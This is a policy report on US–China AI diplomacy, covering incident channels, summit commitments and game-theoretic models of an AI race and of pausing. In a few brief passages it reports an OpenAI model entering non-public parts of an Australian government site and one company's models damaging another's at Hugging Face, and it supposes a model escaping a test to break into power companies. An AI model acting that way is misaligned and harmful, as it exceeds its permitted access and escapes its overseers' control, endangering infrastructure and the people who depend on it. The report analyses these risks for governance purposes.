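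Chinese companies have been more explicit than the government about aiming for AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence that treated AGI as a starting point. Under his plan, models would first learn from human knowledge, then use tools to act on their own, and then gather data from the physical world and improve themselves until they surpassed people. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also named AGI as his company's goal. These statements help attract investors and staff, and Alibaba has cloud services to sell. But American companies have the same motives, and observers generally take their ambitions seriously.

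The Chinese state finances some of this work. It set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Two months later, it announced a venture fund that it hoped would attract a trillion yuan for AI and other advanced technologies. The Party's Politburo had called for attention to *tongyong* AI in April 2023. The word can mean "general", as in AGI, or "general-purpose", so analysts have used the statement to support opposite conclusions.

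Spending is also an ambiguous guide to intentions. China invests far less in AI data centres than the United States does, which could mean that its leaders do not believe superintelligence is imminent, or that they cannot buy enough chips. To tell these explanations apart, observers would have to see what Beijing did with a large supply of compute, but export controls prevent it from getting one.

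People in the laboratories feel pressure to compete, whatever their government intends. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. Liu expects AI to match his own work within a year, but he sees no point in holding back because other companies would carry on, so he feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He wants frontier AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the best of it. His reasoning closely resembles Amodei's, but from the Chinese side.

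The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to stay near the frontier and profit from AI everywhere else, while several Chinese companies have larger ambitions. It might therefore be easier for Beijing to accept a limit on superintelligence than for a government that had staked its future on building it first. But if American companies seemed close to a decisive breakthrough, Chinese leaders might decide that they were in a race after all and change course.

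### The China argument in American politics

Much of the American debate about China is really about regulation at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling the new president that America "must win the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar case in an essay against safety regulation that called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

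In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri analyses the argument governments use against AI safety rules. They reason that the rules slow their companies down, that a slower country will fall behind, and that falling behind would endanger national security. Abiri calls giving up safety rules for the sake of security the "Regulation Sacrifice". Any government can use this argument, and each one that does gives its rival another reason to do the same.

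Abiri thinks the bargain fails to deliver what it promises. He argues that a lead in AI does not last, citing the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that weak oversight makes a country less secure by leaving dangerous tools within reach of hostile states and terrorists. The first argument looks weaker in late 2026, when several analysts think the gap is growing again, but the argument about dangerous tools does not depend on who is ahead.

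In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander addresses the same argument by estimating how much safety rules would slow the US. He divides the race into compute, models and applications, and starts from an American compute advantage of about ten to one. He estimates that concrete safety rules would reduce the lead by only 1–2%. At 2%, a tenfold advantage would become 9.8-fold, and a nine-month lead would shrink by about five days.

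The estimate is rough, and a badly written law could cost more. But the United States would still be well ahead even at several times the cost, so the China argument is a poor objection to ordinary requirements such as testing models or publishing safety plans. It is a much better objection to a long pause by the United States alone, which the 1–2% estimate does not cover.

Opponents of Amodei's essay tended to treat the two cases as one. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, although Amodei had asked for coordinated pacing and for measures to hold China back. Others who want America to win also want stronger precautions. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that America "must win the AI race with China" and that Anthropic's Mythos model had underscored the risks of frontier AI. Feith mainly complained that smuggling and loopholes were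 letting American technology reach China.

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson from the short American lead. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, longer than any plausible American lead, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough and Washington would probably need an agreement with Beijing. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", largely because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long safety research will take and whether Chinese leaders would respond to an American pause with restraint.

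Warnings about competition with China do not always persuade Congress. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI for up to ten years, and supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the measure. That December, Trump pursued the same aim through an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

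### Voters and the new Congress

American voters are more cautious than their president. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in October that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question mentioned a treaty, inspections or the risk of falling behind China, so the answers show unease about the pace of AI, not support for any particular limit.

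*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found that people in Asia were more excited about AI and less nervous about it than people in Europe and North America. Chinese leaders worry about unrest even though they do not face competitive elections, but nothing suggests that the public is pressing them to slow down.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided many races, but that campaign groups favouring safety did well and industry-backed groups did poorly. It also concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. In September, Garekar had thought such legislation unlikely before a major incident.

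The new Congress takes office in January 2027 and could require testing, outside evaluators or even limits on the pace of development. Trump could veto any of these, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Congress also cannot negotiate with Beijing on the president's behalf. Many Democrats support strict controls on chip sales, so a Congress more willing to regulate American companies may be no more willing to relax them in return for a limit on China's AI development.

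## What have the two governments agreed so far?

Since May 2024, the two governments have held a few talks on AI and supported each other's resolutions at the United Nations. They have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that each side should be able to warn the other about AI incidents. Presidents and their officials made these commitments, and none is a treaty or limits how capable a model may become.

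### Talks and declarations in 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the other. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. They issued no joint statement. Officials spoke of a second round that August, but it had not taken place when Biden left office.

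The two governments found it easier to agree at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among the co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote. Such resolutions are recommendations, and these two do not cover military AI. The American text urges states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese text calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats can use to argue against export controls. Neither resolution created a way to check what states do, so each government could support the other's text without changing its own policy.

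The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons, made in Lima on 16 November 2024 and published by both governments, was more specific. It required no change in US policy, because the United States had adopted the same position in 2022. It was a bigger step for China, which two months earlier had declined to endorse a set of principles on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported at a conference in Seoul.

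The Lima statement does not define human control. A president could personally order a launch and still depend on AI for the warning of an attack, the assessment of who was responsible and the list of possible responses, with only minutes to question any of it. The two governments have announced no follow-up talks on at which of these steps a person must be able to intervene, or on how either side could check that the other complies.

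### From Paris to Beijing

In February 2025, China signed the Paris declaration, a general call by about 60 countries for inclusive, sustainable and safe AI. The United States refused to sign. The declaration restricted nobody, so the American refusal removed no existing limit. Refusing to sign did not necessarily mean indifference to the dangers of AI, since Britain also stayed out, partly because it thought the text did not address national security enough. But the American refusal showed that the new administration would not support even the kind of loose multilateral language its predecessor had sponsored.

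Trump has preferred to deal with Xi directly. According to the Chinese account of their October 2025 meeting in South Korea, Xi named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, but no AI talks followed that winter. In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House announced that the two leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). Former American officials defended the plan, arguing that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sound reason to talk even if no limit results, though it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose little.

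### The Washington summit of September 2026

The talks began four months later, on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, reported that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned the subject in a single sentence and did not describe the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal and that the talks had excluded export controls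 on chips.

Trade negotiators handled the AI talks in New York, whereas diplomats and security officials had handled those in Geneva. China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The arrangement has the advantage that trade officials meet often and report to people close to both leaders, but the AI talks might well stop if tariff negotiations broke down.

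Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews, reproduces the two passages on AI. They are nearly identical, but they differ on three details:

- **The name.** The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not mention super intelligence.
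- **Its status.** In the American version the two countries "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese version they "agree on the establishment" of it.
- **The next meeting.** The Americans promised an exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026".

Despite the American name, both governments described the subject as the "risks and benefits" of the technology. Neither list commits them to discuss whether anyone should build superintelligence.

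Both governments also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as its seventh item. It also includes a commitment by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could help in any military emergency, but the published summary does not connect it with AI.

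A week after the summit, Washington had yet to propose the notification system, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, quoted people connected with the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?"). They said the two sides had left the details for November because time had been very short.

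Yuyuan Tantian went on to describe those details. Negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it fails to report. The last point is unusual because a penalty for failing to report would make reporting mandatory. The account also called for more countries to have a say. It cannot commit the Chinese government, but its list is more demanding than anything either government has published.

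Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, discuss keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. China's public summary of the September agreement does not list the first two subjects, and an exchange of best practices would not oblige either country to test anything. In a Chinese opinion article two weeks later, Abiri argued that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring it much closer to a common rule.

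### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the atmosphere was warm but the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved.

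The next day Bessent went further, saying in a television interview that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which he called a major achievement, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement. Chinese officials may have left it out, or Bessent may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as a firmer commitment. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, Bessent is the only source for it.

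Even that description is inconsistent. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decision, then of "major military actions", and finally of launching a "major military operation". A drone that selects and attacks a vehicle by itself would violate the first version, but might be allowed under the last if a commander had ordered the operation it was part of. Both countries are developing weapons with autonomous functions, so the choice between "any" and "major" would determine whether they had to give anything up. Either version would go further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

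### Has the dialogue met, and what would trigger an alert?

China's commerce ministry, at least, counts the New York talks of 20 September as a first exchange, but they took place before the leaders agreed to establish the dialogue. The second exchange was due in November. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still "currently establishing" the dialogue (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*), and a week later the governments had announced no date. Either government could argue that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen met the deadline, but neither seems to have done so, nor does either appear to have announced a separate session by early December. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

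The incident channel is just as unfinished. The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not said who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

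The incidents of 2026 show why the missing definition matters. The original American proposal covered only incidents that could affect national security. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, because developers worldwide use its services, but an American official could also treat it as one American company's models damaging another company. OpenAI also disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The United States would presumably tell Australia about such an incident, but nothing the United States and China have published indicates whether it would have to tell China.

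It may also be unclear which government should report an incident involving an open-weight model. Bessent wants each nation to report serious incidents involving "its models". If criminals in Europe modified a Chinese model and ran it on rented American chips, both governments could reasonably say that the incident was not theirs to report. Governments also can't warn each other about incidents they don't know about, so the channel will depend on companies promptly telling officials about their own failures.

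The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem by specifying in writing which incidents each had to report to the other. They opened their hotline in 1963, and a 1971 agreement required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Christopher LaRoche also looks back to Cold War crisis contacts in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes. He argues that Washington and Beijing lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

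Suppose an American model escaped during a test and began breaking into Chinese power companies. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion coming from American servers. A quick message from the US government could explain that it was an accident and help them shut the model down. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message to disguise it. China would therefore need a way to check the explanation, such as technical records from the test, which the model's developer might not want to hand over. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That would be easier to accept, but such information might not be enough to show whether a real incident was an accident.

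### What kinds of limit are these?

The table sorts each commitment by the kinds of limit that this report began with, from incident warnings to a pause.

| Commitment | Kind of limit | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None | Dialogue |
| UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | None, though the American text discourages some uses | Non-binding resolutions |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Ban on a particular use | Political declaration by both |
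| Paris declaration, February 2025 | None | Political declaration, signed by China only |
| New AI safety talks, May 2026 | None | Dialogue |
| AI or "SI" Dialogue, September 2026 | None yet; Washington wants to discuss testing before release | Dialogue |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Incident warning | Announced by both, without published rules |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication, September 2026 | None, and not specific to AI | Planned memorandum |
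| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Ban on a particular use | Spoken claim by the American side only |

None of the commitments caps compute or requires a pause, and testing before release appears only as a topic for discussion. If a company in either country secretly trained a model ten times as capable as today's best and kept it away from weapons, neither the company nor its government would break any of these commitments. If the model then caused a serious accident, the government might have to report it.

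Xi's remark about human control comes closest to implying a limit on AI capability. If AI must always remain under human control, developers should arguably not build models that they cannot show they control, which would limit capability until methods of control catch up. Neither government has drawn this conclusion. To make it a rule, they would have to agree on what control means, who tests for it and what a company must do if its model fails. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

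### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters value the talks for what they may lead to. The September summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups were important because they could stop disputes from escalating. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the notification mechanism set a precedent that other countries might follow. Officials who deal with each other regularly learn whom to call and how the other government makes decisions. They may also settle definitions that a later treaty would need.

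The Cold War offers some evidence, though weak, that small agreements lead to larger ones. The two superpowers agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. Their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came a year before their first treaty limiting missiles. But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments into wanting a treaty as well as a hotline. The small agreements may have come first because they were easier, and the same change of mind might have produced the large ones without them.

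The two countries' own history is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders have withdrawn contact when relations were bad, which is when a channel for AI incidents would be most useful. The Geneva talks did not become regular either, since a new administration had to start again two years later.

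Critics can also argue that small steps take the place of real limits. Trump refused a slowdown on 13 September and less than two weeks later had an agreement on AI safety to announce. A government that can point to a dialogue and a hotline will feel less pressure to restrict its companies, particularly if few voters know how little the hotline covers. The arrangement also lets Washington appear responsible without slowing down, and it gives Beijing recognition as an equal in AI diplomacy without requiring it to accept inspections.

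The objection would be stronger if a limit had been within reach. In September 2026 neither government was offering one, so the alternative to a hotline was probably no agreement at all. Talks are more likely to take the place of a limit after the next major accident, when the public may demand restrictions and officials could offer another round of talks instead. The critics would be right if meetings led only to more meetings, so much depends on whether the negotiators write down what the two sides have so far left vague. A binding limit would need a shared definition of a serious loss of control and a deadline for reporting one, and both would also be useful for a hotline.

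## When would it be rational for a state to accept a limit?

Neither government offered to limit its frontier models in September 2026. A common explanation is that each is better off racing no matter what the other does, even if both would prefer that nobody raced. According to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, this explanation holds only if governments think a shared catastrophe would be fairly mild, or fairly unlikely, compared with the benefits of winning.

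### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that simultaneously choose either a steady pace of development or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. One of them is certain to build AGI first, and it gains more than the other. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either country accelerates, both bear the risks of a more dangerous technology.

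Suppose being first is worth 10 points, being second is worth nothing, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. If acceleration takes 2 points from each country, the average payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| Shared cost of 2 | China: steady | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: steady** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **US: accelerated** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

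If China keeps a steady pace, the United States does better by accelerating (6 points instead of 5). If China accelerates, the United States still does better by accelerating (3 points instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 3 points each, although each would get 5 if both kept a steady pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help because each country would gain by breaking its own.

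Now suppose the shared cost is 4 points and nothing else changes.

| Shared cost of 4 | China: steady | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: steady** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **US: accelerated** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

A country now does better to keep a steady pace if its rival does, but it still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates. There are therefore two stable outcomes. Both countries prefer the slower one, but each will keep a steady pace only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust game or a stag hunt, the latter after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

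The change occurs when the shared loss exceeds a country's expected gain from accelerating alone. If *A* is the value of being first, *B* the value of being second, and *x* the chance that a steady country still beats an accelerating one, that gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In this example, the gain is 0.3 × 10, or 3 points.

The same numbers show how much trust an agreement needs. At a shared cost of 4, a country that keeps a steady pace does 1 point better than if it had accelerated when its rival also keeps a steady pace, and 3 points worse when its rival accelerates. It should keep a steady pace only if it is at least 75% confident that its rival will too. At a shared cost of 6, 50% would be enough. The higher the shared cost, the less confidence each side needs, and verification can provide some of that confidence.

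*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the condition as a probability. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone either gains a prize worth *W* or, with probability *q*, causes a disaster of size *D*. If its rival has stopped, the country should stop too when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make stopping worthwhile. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50%. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped, but that harm matters a great deal to a country unsure whether its rival has stopped.

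Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the race to superintelligence as a trust game, but they do not expect arms control to work for AI in general, because inspections could expose military secrets and only a very large shared danger would justify that risk. By this reasoning, governments have more reason to accept a limit on superintelligence than on AI as a whole. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concludes that adding cumulative existential risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

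### What if each side cares mainly about its lead?

So far each country has counted only its own gains and losses. Governments also care about relative gains, meaning advantage measured against a rival. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write a state's security as

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *m<sub>i</sub>* − ψ*m<sub>j</sub>*,

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is its own AI capability, *m<sub>j</sub>* is its rival's, and ψ is how much the rival's capability troubles it. A state that slows down for the sake of safety loses security if the other keeps going. Catalini and colleagues conclude that both will cut safety work to the minimum, and they call the result a prisoner's dilemma.

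The formula by itself supports that name only when ψ is greater than 1. If racing raises each side's capability by *g*, each side's security changes by *g*(1 − ψ). When ψ is below 1, both gain from the race and there is no dilemma. When ψ is exactly 1, the race leaves each side's security unchanged. The formula also has no term for catastrophe, so it cannot show whether fear of one would persuade either state to stop.

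The model shows which agreements a rivalrous state would resist. Suppose American capability is 10, Chinese capability is 8 and ψ is 1, so American security is 2. An agreement that let them rise to 11 and 10 would reduce American security to 1, even though American AI had improved. A government with these preferences could accept equal reductions but would oppose a common ceiling that let its rival catch up.

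### Why a close race is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

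Teams also differ in "enmity", *e*, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When both teams know each other's capability, the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its payoff if it won. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*.

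Between bitter enemies (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is thus 90% with a lead of 0.1 and 50% with a lead of 0.5. The model is far too simple for these figures to be used as forecasts, but it is plausible that a leader with a rival close behind has little time for precautions.

Knowledge about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues model two teams that are bitter enemies, each with a capability anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67%, because teams that discover they are close take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding teams usually raises the danger, and they suggest reducing enmity and merging teams.

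In the model, a disaster is no worse than losing the race, even at maximum enmity. A government that fears human extinction would consider the disaster worse.

### What would make each side prefer a pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Their two states choose between racing and pausing, and four quantities determine which is better:

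- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's advantage.
- **The winner's advantage (*W*)** runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled AI (*C*)** is how bad a catastrophe would be, with a safe win worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is how loosely capability predicts who wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses is perfectly safe, while a state that races has a safety level, *s*, of 0.85, so there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They chose that figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, so it is a judgement based on opinions, not a measured risk.

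If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. With a gap of 0.1 and uncertainty of 0.1, the leader wins about 73% of the time. Racing against a rival that has paused is equivalent to gaining 1 − *s*, or 0.15, in capability. If only the leader races, its effective lead grows to 0.25 and it wins 92% of the time. If only the follower races, the leader is effectively 0.05 behind and wins 38% of the time. The longer formulas in the paper's appendix give the same results.

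The next step is to find how bad a catastrophe must be before each state prefers to pause. Suppose the winner takes everything, so a safe loss is worth 0. If both pause, the follower's average payoff is 0.269, which is simply its chance of winning. If it races alone, its chance of winning rises to 0.622, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. It therefore prefers to pause when

0.269 ≥ 0.622 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*),

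or when *C* is at least 2.8. For the leader, the same comparison is 0.731 ≥ 0.924 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which requires a *C* of only 0.4. The leader is already likely to win, so racing adds just 19 percentage points to its chances, compared with 35 for the follower.

Pausing while the other side races requires much greater fear of catastrophe.

| | Smallest *C* at which it pauses if the other pauses | Smallest *C* at which it pauses even if the other races |
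|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Combining these thresholds gives four "worlds". In **preemption**, a race is the only stable outcome. In **trust**, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, as in the second payoff table above. In **harmony**, only a mutual pause is stable. In **subversion**, the leader is frightened enough to pause whatever happens, and the follower uses the pause to try to overtake it.

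The next table gives the values of *C* that produce each world for three sizes of gap.

| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

These values only partly support Roussel and colleagues' claim that preemption is most common when the two sides are nearly level. At parity, a mutual race can continue until *C* reaches 8.9, compared with 1.4 at a gap of 0.2, so close rivals can remain stuck in a race even when both are very afraid of its result. But a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower cost at parity (1.6) than at a gap of 0.1 (2.8). Whether close rivals race or pause therefore depends heavily on trust. With a large gap, trust matters less, and the main problem is a follower that still hopes to overtake.

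Other changes can also make a pause easier to accept. At a gap of 0.1, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the follower's threshold from 2.8 to 1.7, because losing is less bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 1.2, because racing then does less to improve the follower's chances. But if racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, the threshold would rise to 4.8, making a pause harder to accept.

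### Does a pause preserve the lead?

The leader is so willing to pause in this model because the "pause" is really slower and perfectly safe development, which preserves the American lead if the United States is ahead. Someone still wins after both states pause, and the leader does so 73% of the time.

Under a lasting ban, by contrast, neither state would ever build superintelligence. Suppose each valued that outcome at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. With the same odds for a state that broke the ban, the leader would need a *C* of at least 2.1 to prefer complying, while the follower would need only 0.3. The leader would be more reluctant because a permanent ban would end a race it expected to win. Washington might therefore find a temporary pause more attractive than Beijing would, while Beijing might accept a permanent ban on superintelligence more readily.

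Roussel and colleagues give a state that races alone a fixed advantage of 0.15, however long its rival pauses, but a Chinese company that kept working through a two-year American pause would gain far more than one that worked through a two-month pause. Their model also doesn't convert months or chips into units of capability, so nobody can use its table to find the answer for the real American lead.

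### As the finish comes closer

Countries make this decision more than once. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. That threat can keep both at a steady pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries do better when neither accelerates than when both do. The threat becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because a country that accelerates might build AGI before its rival can retaliate.

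Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines this last stage and reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Suppose deployment costs 1, the system is safe with probability 0.8, and a catastrophe would cost each player 20. If the prize is *V* and the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

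- first to deploy: 0.8*V* − (0.2 × 20) − 1
- second: −(0.2 × 20).

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds 1.25. But deployment has a positive expected value for the first player only when *V* exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In it, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because being second would be worse. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead of 20, the region would extend from 1.25 to 26.25, because the greater danger would lower the expected value of deploying without changing the point above which players deploy.

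The same thing happens in the simpler payoff tables. If China accelerates, the United States gains 3 points by accelerating too, whether the shared cost is 2 or 4, because it will bear that cost either way. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because, in their model, a leader that pauses while its rival races still wins safely 38% of the time. They and Tan disagree about whether a state can reduce the risk of catastrophe by holding back alone.

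An effective agreement would add an option missing from Tan's comparison, in which neither side deploys. The catastrophe would then be avoidable, so its size would matter again. The cancellation explains why a race is hard to leave once it has started, but it does not show that a reliable agreement to stop would be irrational.

A government that thinks its own AI is less likely than its rival's to cause a catastrophe has an extra reason to go first, and that reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. If it thinks the difference is 10 percentage points, being first is worth an extra 2 points when the catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 points, and an extra 10 when the loss would be 100. Both governments can believe their own AI is safer, but at most one can be right. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as having justified building powerful AI on similar grounds.

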